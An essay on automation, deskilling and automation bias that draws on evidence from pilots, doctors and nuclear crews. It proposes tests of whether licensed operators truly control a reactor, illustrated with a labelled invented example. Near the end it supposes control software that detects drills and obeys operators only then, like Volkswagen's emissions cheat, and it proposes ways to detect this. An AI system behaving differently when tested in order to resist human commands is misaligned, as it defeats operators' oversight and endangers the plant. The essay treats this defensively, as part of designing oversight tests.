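On an ordinary shift, automatic controls keep a reactor's pressure, temperature and water levels steady, other automatic systems are ready to shut it down, and the operators mostly watch. When something fails, the operators may have to do by hand what they have watched the equipment do for months.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation leaves operators less prepared for the tasks they still have to do. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, which often means the rare and difficult cases. People prepare for these partly by handling easy cases, which the automation has taken over.

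Manual skills deteriorate when people don't use them. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while an unpractised one overshoots, corrects, and then can't tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from his own corrections. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades without use, and people who learned it only in a classroom may never have understood much of it. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually run processes might come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over an automated plant in a hurry has to act without that preparation, usually when something has already gone wrong.

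Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) reported a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the operators who replaced them would lack those skills.

Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Alarms help, but someone has to notice when they fail. Keeping a log doesn't solve the problem, because operators can write down numbers without taking them in. Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a controller adds water as fast as a leak removes it, the water level stays steady until the controller can add no more.

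Bainbridge still thought reliable automatic protection was essential for failures that develop within seconds, and gave the example of a pressurized-water reactor. She wanted operators to control the process by hand for a short time each shift or, where that was impractical, to practise on a simulator. Because nobody can simulate unknown faults, she wanted the training to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She concluded that the most reliable automation might need the greatest investment in training.

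Her paper draws on other people's research and contains no new experiment. She makes two separate claims, that people lose skills over years of disuse and that they lose track of a process while automation is running it. Later evidence is stronger for some parts of these claims than for others.

### Pilots without their automation

Airline pilots have delegated much of their work to computers for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 active Boeing 747-400 pilots, who had flown an average of nearly 18,000 hours each, in a simulator and removed the automation piece by piece.

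The pilots' hand-flying skills had mostly survived. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised flying with all the automatic aids off, yet the group made few serious errors when they had to. The pilots sometimes did worse with partial automation than with none. During a missed approach, when a pilot abandons a landing and climbs away, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds when they steered by hand while the computer gave guidance and controlled the thrust. They missed two of 32 when those aids were also off.

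The pilots did much worse when navigating without the flight computer, although they could still operate the older radio equipment. Four failed to begin a descent they had just read aloud from the chart. Three went below the minimum safe altitude for the approach, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Only one pilot completed the whole sequence without such an error. The pilots had trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was and what had to happen next, which the computer normally does for them.

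Casner and colleagues also falsified some instruments and secretly disabled the system that would have warned the pilots:

| Fault | Pilots who mentioned a problem | Visibly checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lags | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Heading indicator is off | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
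| All airspeed readings are wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many kept following the faulty instrument, much as the operators at Three Mile Island kept trusting a misleading panel. Pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument faults in their regular training did no better than the others. The researchers suggested that this practice might cover only a few familiar failures, and requalification scenarios may have the same weakness.

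About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. When the automation was flying, they were thinking about something other than the flight 20 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent when they flew by hand without guidance. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). This fits Bainbridge's account, but a correlation among 16 people can't show that the wandering caused the errors.

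A more basic limit is that the study had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group who had flown without automation, so some of the weak performance may not be a loss of skill. The copilot was also told not to point out problems, though a real one would.

### Doctors before and after AI

Measuring a loss of skill requires a baseline score from before the automation arrived. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) had a baseline from four Polish clinics. The clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible polyps on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. They then switched the system on or off according to the date, so the same doctors kept doing some examinations without it.

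The measure was the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. In examinations without AI, the share fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) in the three months before the system arrived to 22.4 percent (145 of 648) in the three months after. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

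The doctors had built up their skill over an average of 27 years, and three months is a short time to lose it. Budzyń and colleagues suspected that the doctors had come to rely on the system and were less motivated and focused without it. If so, the result is evidence about attention more than about skill, and the remedy might be different.

Something other than the AI may also have caused the fall. The study was observational, and the patients differed between the two periods it compared. The second group was slightly younger, which lowers the expected rate, but it included more men, which raises it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for both. Workload was harder to adjust for. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have found less because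 they were busier. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

Norwegian researchers ran a prospective trial on the same question from November 2021 to June 2025, and Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the Polish study, took part. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that needs no laboratory test. In the table, an odds ratio below 1 means that doctors found less after using AI.

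| Unaided examinations | Before AI | After AI | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 22.4% | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

The apparent improvement in the last row mostly reflects which doctors did the examinations. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase, and they were among those who found the fewest polyps. The gain almost disappears once the model adjusts for differences between doctors.

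The Norwegian trial found no sign of lost skill, but the intervals for the two experienced groups overlap, so a modest loss would fit both the Norwegian and Polish results. The Norwegian doctors also lost the AI altogether, while the Polish doctors alternated between working with and without it. Doctors who expect to have the AI again tomorrow may behave differently from those who know it is gone.

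A three-year study at a single centre also found no decline in unaided detection. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved, even without the AI, and weaker ones stayed about the same. The researchers included developers of the system, which is a reason for some caution.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, objected to reading the Polish result as a simple loss. When a tool reliably does part of a job, they argued, people sensibly put their effort into other parts, and this becomes dangerous only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the tool fails or misleads. In a reply printed with the letter, three of the Polish study's authors called their own work hypothesis-generating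 and asked for trials to establish whether the effect was real. That seems the right weight to give it.

### Accepting wrong advice

A person who has kept their skills can still make mistakes by deferring to a machine. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate breast X-rays on a standard scale and showed them suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. In the main set of 40 cases, 12 suggestions were deliberately wrong.

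When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct in about 20 percent of cases, and even the most experienced in only about 45 percent. The experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without any.

Each radiologist worked alone, whereas operators check each other. That safeguard weakens if they all see the same computer recommendation. In the invented tube rupture, a reactor operator read out an alarm that contradicted her supervisor's diagnosis. She might have kept quiet if a computer had also named the wrong generator.

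### Evidence from nuclear control rooms

The best evidence about nuclear operators is less gloomy and comes from Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who have studied automation with licensed operators on the Halden research simulator. Their 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, listed experiments going back to 1997 on subjects such as trust in automation and automated procedures. In its subtitle, they called four of their studies a "road to disillusionment".

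The lumberjack effect, named after the saying that taller trees fall harder, is the idea that more automation improves performance and lightens the workload while it works, but makes people do worse when it fails because they have lost track of what is happening. A 2014 analysis of 18 experiments supported the idea, though few of the experiments involved professionals doing realistic work. Some researchers no longer believe that more automation brings such a predictable trade-off.

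Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested for such trade-offs among expert operators in a full-scope nuclear simulator. The crews ran test procedures on a plant's pressure relief system, either manually or with a computerised procedure system set to one of three degrees of automation. At some point a valve failed to close.

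More automation did not make the crews significantly worse at dealing with the valve, and their awareness of the situation, as the researchers measured it, improved. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems. In an earlier paper, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they had questioned why design guidance still relied on models that predicted so little about real work.

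Some of the people behind the 2014 analysis, including Wickens and Onnasch, replied in the same issue of the journal with *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They welcomed a test with real operators but thought it had tested the wrong thing, because the valve failed while the automation kept working. In their view, a fair test would have made the procedure system stop working or recommend a wrong step. A working system that helps people manage faults might well improve how they handle a stuck valve.

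They also objected to the awareness measure, which tested whether operators knew which plant readings were important. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Operators did report feeling more out of touch as the automation increased, which points to the trade-off. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate loss because it had only eight crews in each condition. With eight crews, a paired comparison has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is roughly 1.2 times as large as the typical spread in the crews' individual differences.

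The objection about what failed is the most serious. It leaves the study with a narrower but still useful finding, that automating a procedure need not stop trained crews from noticing and handling a fault in the plant. Wickens and colleagues accepted that whether their effect holds in complex real work is still an open question. The burden of proof is partly theirs, because a model built mostly on laboratory tasks needs evidence from professionals before anyone uses it to design a control room.

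Neither side's experiments test Bainbridge's claim about years of disuse. The crews already had their skills when they came to the simulator. A session can show whether they lose track of the plant that day, but not how ten years with the same system would affect them or someone who had never worked without it.

### Tools that find, recommend or act

A computerised procedure can be little more than a page on a screen. More advanced versions show the plant readings for each step, check whether the step's conditions are met, or carry out a series of steps once the operator agrees. The newest large American reactors, Vogtle Units 3 and 4 in Georgia, have computerised procedures in their control rooms.

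Nuclear plants have used AI mainly to search documents. In November 2024, Pacific Gas and Electric announced that its Diablo Canyon plant in California would use Neutron Enterprise, a search tool from the company Atomic Canyon, with a wider rollout planned for 2025. The tool helps staff search the plant's enormous technical records and does not operate the reactor. Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory have gone beyond search by connecting PRO-AID, a fault-diagnosis program, to a language model that explains the program's conclusions to an operator.

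People tend to call all of these "AI in the control room", but they take different work away from the operator:

| What the tool does | What the operator still does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a document | Diagnoses the problem, chooses the response and carries it out | The tool returns the wrong procedure or an old version |
| Recommends a diagnosis or action | Judges the advice and carries out the response | The operator accepts bad advice, or gradually stops diagnosing independently |
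| Takes the action | Watches, and takes over if necessary | The operator notices too late or is out of practice |

A search tool would not have helped the crew that isolated the wrong steam generator, because it would have found the isolation procedure they asked for without correcting their diagnosis. A tool that recommended a diagnosis might have pointed to the correct generator, and a rule banning all such tools would give up that benefit. But a crew using such a tool would get less practice at diagnosis, which Three Mile Island showed to be the hardest part of the job. Bainbridge similarly wrote in 1983 that operators who follow a computer's advice react more slowly than those who work out the actions themselves, and get no practice in being "intelligent".

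Software can also easily cross these boundaries without anyone deciding that it should. A search tool that lists ten documents leaves the choice to the operator. If a later version shows one procedure with a summary of what to do next, it has begun to recommend, even if the licensee still calls it a search tool. Reviewers should look at what the software displays during an event and identify which decisions the operator no longer has to make.

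### Operators at plants that need little from them

Some new reactors are meant to cool themselves after an accident through gravity and natural circulation, with little or no action by operators. Part 53 of the NRC's regulations, a newer set of licensing rules meant to fit many reactor designs, leaves more of the operators' testing to each licensee. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Training, examination, and proficiency program*, which is section 53.780, differs from the older rules in several ways:

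| | Existing large reactors (Part 55) | Part 53, section 53.780 |
|---|---|---|
| Requalification examination | An operating test every year and a written paper in each programme | A complete examination at least every 24 months |
| Methods and pass marks | The regulation requires a written paper and an operating test | The licensee proposes them and the NRC approves them |
| Operator who fails | The NRC "may require" more training before a return to duty | Comes off licensed duties until retrained and re-examined successfully |
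| Staying in practice | 56 or 60 hours on shift each quarter | A proficiency programme that the licensee writes and the NRC approves |

The newer rule is stricter about failure, because operators who fail come off duty automatically. It also requires the licensee to promptly send the NRC a summary of every operator's results and to let an NRC representative attend the examination. It doesn't require a yearly simulator test, but a licensee could still propose one, and the NRC could refuse to approve a programme that tested people too rarely or too leniently.

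For new operators, the licensee prepares the examination and the NRC approves it. The NRC may then give the examination or let the licensee do so, and it reviews the graded papers before it decides whether to grant a licence.

The requalification examination must be "valid and reliable" and must sample the topics in the training programme. At a plant with few manual actions, the job analysis behind that programme will produce few manual tasks to test. This is reasonable, because operators do not need to be tested on tasks they will never perform. Bainbridge's argument is a reason to look closely at the few manual tasks that remain, since operators will have almost no chance to practise them at work and two years is a long time to go without using a skill.

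Section 53.780 covers individually licensed operators and senior operators, but Part 53 also has a category of generally licensed reactor operators. In the NRC's October 2024 proposal, this category was for plants that could keep the effects of an accident within safety limits without relying on anyone to act. A general licence would cover anyone in the job who met its conditions, without a personal application to the NRC, and the company would train and examine them under an NRC-approved programme. The rule in force may differ from the proposal, so anyone setting up such a programme needs the current text of the separate sections on general licences.

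The case for lighter licensing depends on the safety analysis. A slow or mistaken operator matters much less than at an older reactor if the plant can protect itself. But if the analysis has missed something, the people on shift will have to deal with an accident that their trainers assumed they would never need to handle.

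## Testing whether people or automation hold control

A licensee could say truthfully that licensed operators are in charge of its reactor, even if software moves most of the valves and suggests most of the diagnoses. To check what "in charge" means there, a tester has to break control down into things that someone can observe. Four conditions cover most of it:

- **Competence:** the people on shift can perform the function themselves in the time the plant allows.
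- **Authority:** the equipment obeys them, even when the automation is calling for something else.
- **Independence:** their judgement doesn't merely repeat the machine's.
- **Routine control:** they exercise control in ordinary operation as well as in emergencies.

A tester should apply these tests to one function at a time, such as regulating feedwater or diagnosing a leak, because people shouldn't control everything. Some failures develop within seconds, and letting a crew block every automatic shutdown would give it more control but make the plant more dangerous. The licensee should therefore first list the functions it claims people control.

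These conditions and the tests based on them below are proposals, but some parts already exist. Requalification scenarios include failures of automatic systems, and researchers have taken automation away from pilots and given radiologists wrong suggestions.

### Meaningful human control

The closest philosophical account comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argued that having a person "in the loop" isn't enough for control, because that person may be able to press a button without having the information to decide whether to press it. They proposed two necessary conditions. The "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts. The "tracing" condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system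 to be in a position to understand what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

Tracking depends on what would happen if the facts were different. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that people know something only when they would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake. It was detecting the snow in the wolf pictures, so it would have misclassified a photograph of a husky in snow.

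A crew that follows good advice may be relying on the screen rather than on its own reading of the plant. Its answers are right either way, so observers cannot tell which it is relying on until the advice conflicts with the plant's actual condition. A test of independence therefore needs some wrong advice, to see whether the crew rejects it, and some right advice, to see whether the crew still accepts it.

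The four conditions concern the people at the facility. The philosophical account is looser in that it allows designers, programmers or lawmakers to hold control without any operator acting directly. A reactor that cools itself could be under meaningful human control through its designers while the people in its control room control very little.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also describe a gap in responsibility that can arise when programmers know a system's limits but assume that its users are responsible for it, while the users accept responsibility but overestimate the system. At a plant, the vendor's engineers might know that nobody has tested the diagnosis software with two broken pipes, while the senior reactor operator assumes that somebody has. An evaluator can easily check for this gap by asking operators what the software can't do and comparing their answers with the vendor's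 list of its limits.

A system can also follow a person's immediate intention and still defeat its purpose. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) takes this distinction from later work on the theory. Suppose an operator sets a water level because she wants the core to stay covered. A controller that masks a growing leak by adding water keeps the water at that level, but only for a while. Evaluators should check both that the valve moved and that the plant ended up in the state the operator needed.

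Tracking and tracing are too general to test directly, so Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2021) set out in *Meaningful human control* to turn them into more specific system properties. For partly automated driving, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combined measurements of drivers' behaviour with questionnaires about their experience. Evaluators at a plant could similarly ask operators, before showing them their scores, how many bad recommendations they think they caught. Comparing the answers with the scores would help distinguish crews that wrongly believe they caught them all from crews that know they rely on the screen, which need different help.

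### The European duty of oversight

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, and its requirements match the four conditions only in part:

| Condition | What Article 14 requires | What it leaves open |
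|---|---|---|
| Competence | Overseers can understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it and interpret its output | Whether they could do the work without it |
| Authority | They can disregard, override or reverse its output, and stop it safely | Whether some other automated path could still act |
| Independence | They can remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | Whether that awareness helps them catch errors |
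| Routine control | Nothing specific | How often people exercise control |

The stop button mentioned in the article would be of limited use at a reactor. The fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, as it did at Three Mile Island, so someone or something still has to cool it.

Article 14 will not apply until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Annex III includes critical infrastructure. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in July postponed the Annex III date from 2 August 2026.

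The Act is European law and doesn't govern American control rooms. Even in Europe, it isn't clear which control-room tools it would cover. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, which refers readers to draft guidelines, gives examples from electricity grids but none from nuclear plants. The page treats AI that detects anomalies to support decisions about critical functions, such as shutdown procedures, as high-risk. But it excludes AI that detects anomalies for a human operator to check, on the grounds that such a tool only enriches the operator's decision.

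Excluding an advisory tool assumes that the operator really checks its recommendations, and that assumption needs testing. A system can also count as a safety component because of what happens when it fails, whatever its makers intended, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*. If crews accept nearly everything the tool recommends, they adopt its errors too, and the argument for excluding it is much weaker.

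### Taking the automation away

To test competence, evaluators turn off the automation without warning and see whether the crew can take over in time. They do this on the simulator during an ordinary training week. They choose both the crew and the session at random, and tell only the people needed to run the test.

Beforehand, they run the same failure with nobody responding and record how long the plant takes to reach a limit that matters, such as the water level that triggers an automatic shutdown. That is the time available, and it starts when the automation fails, even if no alarm sounds. The crew's margin is:

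Margin = time available − (time to notice + time to decide + time to regain steady control)

Recording the three parts separately shows what to fix. A crew that is slow to notice may need a better alarm, while one that notices at once but overshoots for five minutes needs practice.

The automation should run normally for at least half an hour before it fails, since operators' attention to an uneventful display has usually faded by then. The type of failure should also vary from test to test. Software that goes blank is easy to notice, but if a controller freezes at its last setting, everything looks normal until the plant changes. A controller that moves a valve the wrong way may be even harder to handle. Critics noted that the Halden experiment did not include faults of this kind in the automation itself.

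A licensee should record its crews' times before installing new automation. Otherwise, nobody can tell later whether a slow crew lost its skill or never had it.

### Finding out what the equipment obeys

The simulator can't show whether operators have authority over the real equipment, because it contains only what its programmers put in, as the valve at Robinson showed.

Engineers have to test authority on the plant itself, while the equipment is out of service. They make the automation command a valve to open, have an operator command it to close, and see which command the valve follows. They repeat the test from every panel that can operate the valve. Designers deliberately give some protective systems priority over the operator, so the engineers compare each result with the design documents and investigate any difference.

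During normal running, testers can compare the record of commands, including the source of each, with the record of actual valve and pump positions. If the plant records 4,210 valve movements in a month and only 4,203 match a command from an operator or a known controller, somebody has to explain the other seven. The position records should come from separate sensors, and something other than the software under examination should also keep the log.

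### Mixing wrong advice with right

To test whether a crew judges the automation's advice independently, evaluators insert wrong recommendations among correct ones. They score missed errors, where the crew follows wrong advice, and needless overrides, where it rejects correct advice. Both scores are necessary because a crew that rejected every recommendation would never miss an error.

When a test gives a crew wrong advice, the advice should be something the real software could produce, and the panels must show enough information to refute it. Evaluators also need some comparable situations with no advice. Otherwise, they can't tell whether a crew that follows a wrong diagnosis is deferring to the software or is weak at diagnosis.

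Choosing how much of the advice should be wrong is hard. Good software might make one error in several hundred recommendations, but at that rate a test would take years. If a quarter of the recommendations are wrong, the crew will soon become suspicious and perform better than it would on an ordinary night. Spreading the test over months of training helps a little. Evaluators must also tell the crew afterwards which advice was wrong, or the test could leave operators with false beliefs about the plant.

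Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe similar studies as one way to check compliance with Article 14. The people responsible for oversight would monitor a system for a set time, and researchers would measure whether they detected bad outputs and overrode them accurately. The cheaper alternative is a checklist, with items such as whether overseers have had training and whether a stop button exists. Langer and colleagues warn that using a checklist may mean assuming that oversight is effective without establishing it. But empirical tests need people trained in such research, their results may not carry over to other settings, and it isn't clear how often to repeat them after a software update or a change of staff.

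They also point out that in some uses of AI, people disagree about the right answer because fairness has several definitions that can't all be satisfied at once. This difficulty is less serious for a nuclear plant, because the instructor running a simulator test chooses the fault, such as a broken pipe, and so knows what it is.

### Watching people run the plant

Observers test routine control mostly by watching operators, for example as they regulate feedwater by hand during a startup or make a large power change with the control rods in manual. The plant's records of when each controller was in automatic or manual show whether the observed periods were typical. Inspectors no longer have to make separate control-room observations, so under the 2026 rules the licensee would probably have to arrange its own observations.

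Diagnosis has no manual mode that evaluators can switch on to test operators. For minor faults that can wait a few minutes, operators could instead write down their own diagnosis before opening the computer's recommendation. Evaluators would later check how often the two differed and which was right. If the two never differ in a year, the operators may be excellent, or they may be reading the recommendation first.

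The right amount of manual operation is a matter of judgement. Bainbridge suggested a short period every shift. On a running reactor, manual operation adds some risk of an unnecessary shutdown, so the licensee should choose a stable time, announce the period and have someone ready to restore the automation.

The four tests can't all take place on a running plant:

| Condition | On the real plant | On the simulator |
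|---|---|---|
| Competence | Planned periods of hand control only; a surprise withdrawal could cause the accident it is meant to test for | Withdrawal without warning |
| Authority | Conflicting commands on equipment that is out of service; command logs at any time | Shows only what the model contains |
| Independence | Operators' own diagnoses, written before they see the advice | Wrong advice mixed with right |
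| Routine control | Observation and records of manual operation | Can't show it, because a simulator session isn't ordinary operation |

### A crew that takes over well but accepts bad advice

Suppose the imaginary plant with six crews installs software that regulates feedwater and pressure and recommends diagnoses. All the figures that follow are invented. The evaluators draw one crew by lot and withdraw part of the automation in three separate sessions:

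| What fails | Time available | Time to notice | Total time to regain control | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedwater controller freezes during a power reduction | 6 min | 1 min | 3.5 min | 2.5 min |
| Pressure controller opens the spray valves | 9 min | 2 min | 5.5 min | 3.5 min |
| Diagnosis screen goes blank during a small tube leak | 15 min | Under 1 min | 10.5 min | 4.5 min |

The crew passes all three. If the licensee announced that this crew could take over after these failures, it would be right.

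Over the next three months, the evaluators show the same crew 50 recommendations on the simulator, of which ten are wrong:

| | Crew followed it | Crew overrode it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 38 | 2 | 40 |
| Wrong advice | 8 | 2 | 10 |

The crew made the right choice 40 times out of 50, or 80 percent, but a crew that accepted every recommendation without reading it would have scored the same. A more useful figure is the share of wrong advice the crew overrode minus the share of right advice it overrode. Here that is 20 percent minus 5 percent, or 15 points. A perfect crew would score 100. A crew that accepted everything would score zero, and a crew that overrode advice at random would average zero.

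The evaluators also gave the crew ten comparable situations without any advice, and it diagnosed eight correctly. So the crew had kept most of its skill at diagnosis but seldom used it once the software offered an answer. The licensee can claim that this crew is competent to take over the three functions, but not that it diagnoses independently, because a recommendation on the screen largely determines its diagnosis.

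The test included only ten wrong recommendations, so the crew's true rate of accepting them could plausibly be anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent. The other five crews may be better or worse. Neither test provides evidence about authority or routine control.

The results also don't show that the plant should remove the software. Suppose the software is wrong in five of every 1,000 diagnoses and the crew behaves as it did in the test. The crew would accept four of the five errors and override about 50 correct diagnoses. If every one of those overrides led to a mistake, the crew would get about 54 diagnoses wrong. Without the software, the crew would get 200 wrong, at a rate of two errors in ten. If it accepted every diagnosis the software made, it would get five wrong.

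On these figures, the plant is safer when the crew has less control over diagnosis, assuming the software is as reliable in an unusual accident as in a familiar one. But the software's errors would more likely cluster in accidents its designers didn't foresee, when the crew may be the only check left.

The licensee can then hide each recommendation until the operators have entered their own diagnosis, and test again with new examples. Otherwise, it should accept that the software makes the diagnosis, stop describing the output as advice, and hold the software to the standard of a system that the plant's safety depends on.

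### Gaps that drills leave

The licensee can still be wrong about who has control after good results on all four tests. For example, a software update can change which of two conflicting commands takes precedence, so a crew could lose its authority without becoming any less skilled. The engineers need to repeat the conflicting-command test after any update that affects the controls.

A drill can't rule out an automated path that nobody knows about. A vendor's remote connection, or a controller missing from the drawings, might stay idle through every test. Command logs help because they cover the whole year, but a path that could act and never did won't appear in them. To find such paths, engineers have to compare the installed wiring and software with the drawings, and physically disconnect anything that shouldn't be there.

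Staff may also learn the test instead of the job. If the evaluators always withdraw feedwater control, crews will get very good at controlling feedwater. A licensee can check for this by keeping some functions out of the announced programme. If a crew regains control of feedwater in three and a half minutes but takes 14 to stabilise a system that has never appeared in a test, its feedwater time is a poor measure of its general ability. Records of real manual operation are also useful because nobody rehearsed for those occasions.

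Automation could also behave differently during a drill, even if its software is simple. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during them. Control software that could detect a drill, perhaps from the date or from signals that only a simulator sends, might accept operators' commands during drills and resist them at other times.

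For a simple controller, engineers can read the program and look for a rule that makes it behave differently in drills. Software that learned its behaviour from data may have no readable rule, so they would have to compare its behaviour in drills and ordinary handovers. If it gives up control within one second in every drill but takes five seconds on working days, they need to find out why. The best protection is a physical switch that cuts the software off from the equipment, because engineers can test it electrically without relying on the software. But the switch shows only that people can take control back, not whether they or the software were making the decisions before they used it.

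### Whether required oversight gives false assurance

Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green concluded that people can't reliably provide this oversight and often override algorithms wrongly. The policies can therefore create a false sense of security about a faulty algorithm and shift the blame for its mistakes to frontline staff.

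The invented crew shows how this could happen at a plant. Its operators are trained, know that people tend to trust computers too much, and have a button that turns the software off. The licensee could check off all three and honestly report that people oversee the system, even though the crew accepted eight of ten wrong recommendations.

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that after an accident, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, even if that person had little control over the technology. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

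Three Mile Island is one of Elish's main cases. Two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it mainly on human error. The presidential commission described systemic problems, but also wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. Yet the control panel was misleading, a clogged pipe that helped start the accident had caused trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes, but she objects to treating those mistakes separately from the decisions of the designers, managers and regulators who shaped the situation.

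Tests of control could make this unfairness worse. If the software misled an operator, the licensee might cite his pass in a takeover test as proof that he was in control and therefore to blame.

But the same records can protect the operator. If the licensee knows that a crew accepts most of the software's wrong advice, it can hardly describe the next case as one person's lapse. This works only if the results go to the regulator and the licensee treats a bad score as a fault in the whole system, including the software and its display. If the licensee only disciplines the crew, operators will learn to override more advice during tests, which would reduce the number of missed errors without improving their judgement.

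Green's proposal also supports demanding tests. He wants government agencies to produce empirical evidence that human oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and a wrong-advice test could supply some of that evidence. So his criticism applies most strongly to oversight that nobody has tested, or to tests that have no real consequences, such as those where every bad score leads only to another hour of training.

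A licensee should therefore decide before the first session what counts as failure and what will happen after one. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, and that people can justify in hindsight whatever they built. The imaginary plant might decide in advance that a crew accepting more than three of ten wrong recommendations works without the recommendation screen until it passes a retest. The limit of three would be a judgement, much like the NRC's 20 and 40 percent thresholds for failed examinations, but nobody could change it after seeing the scores.
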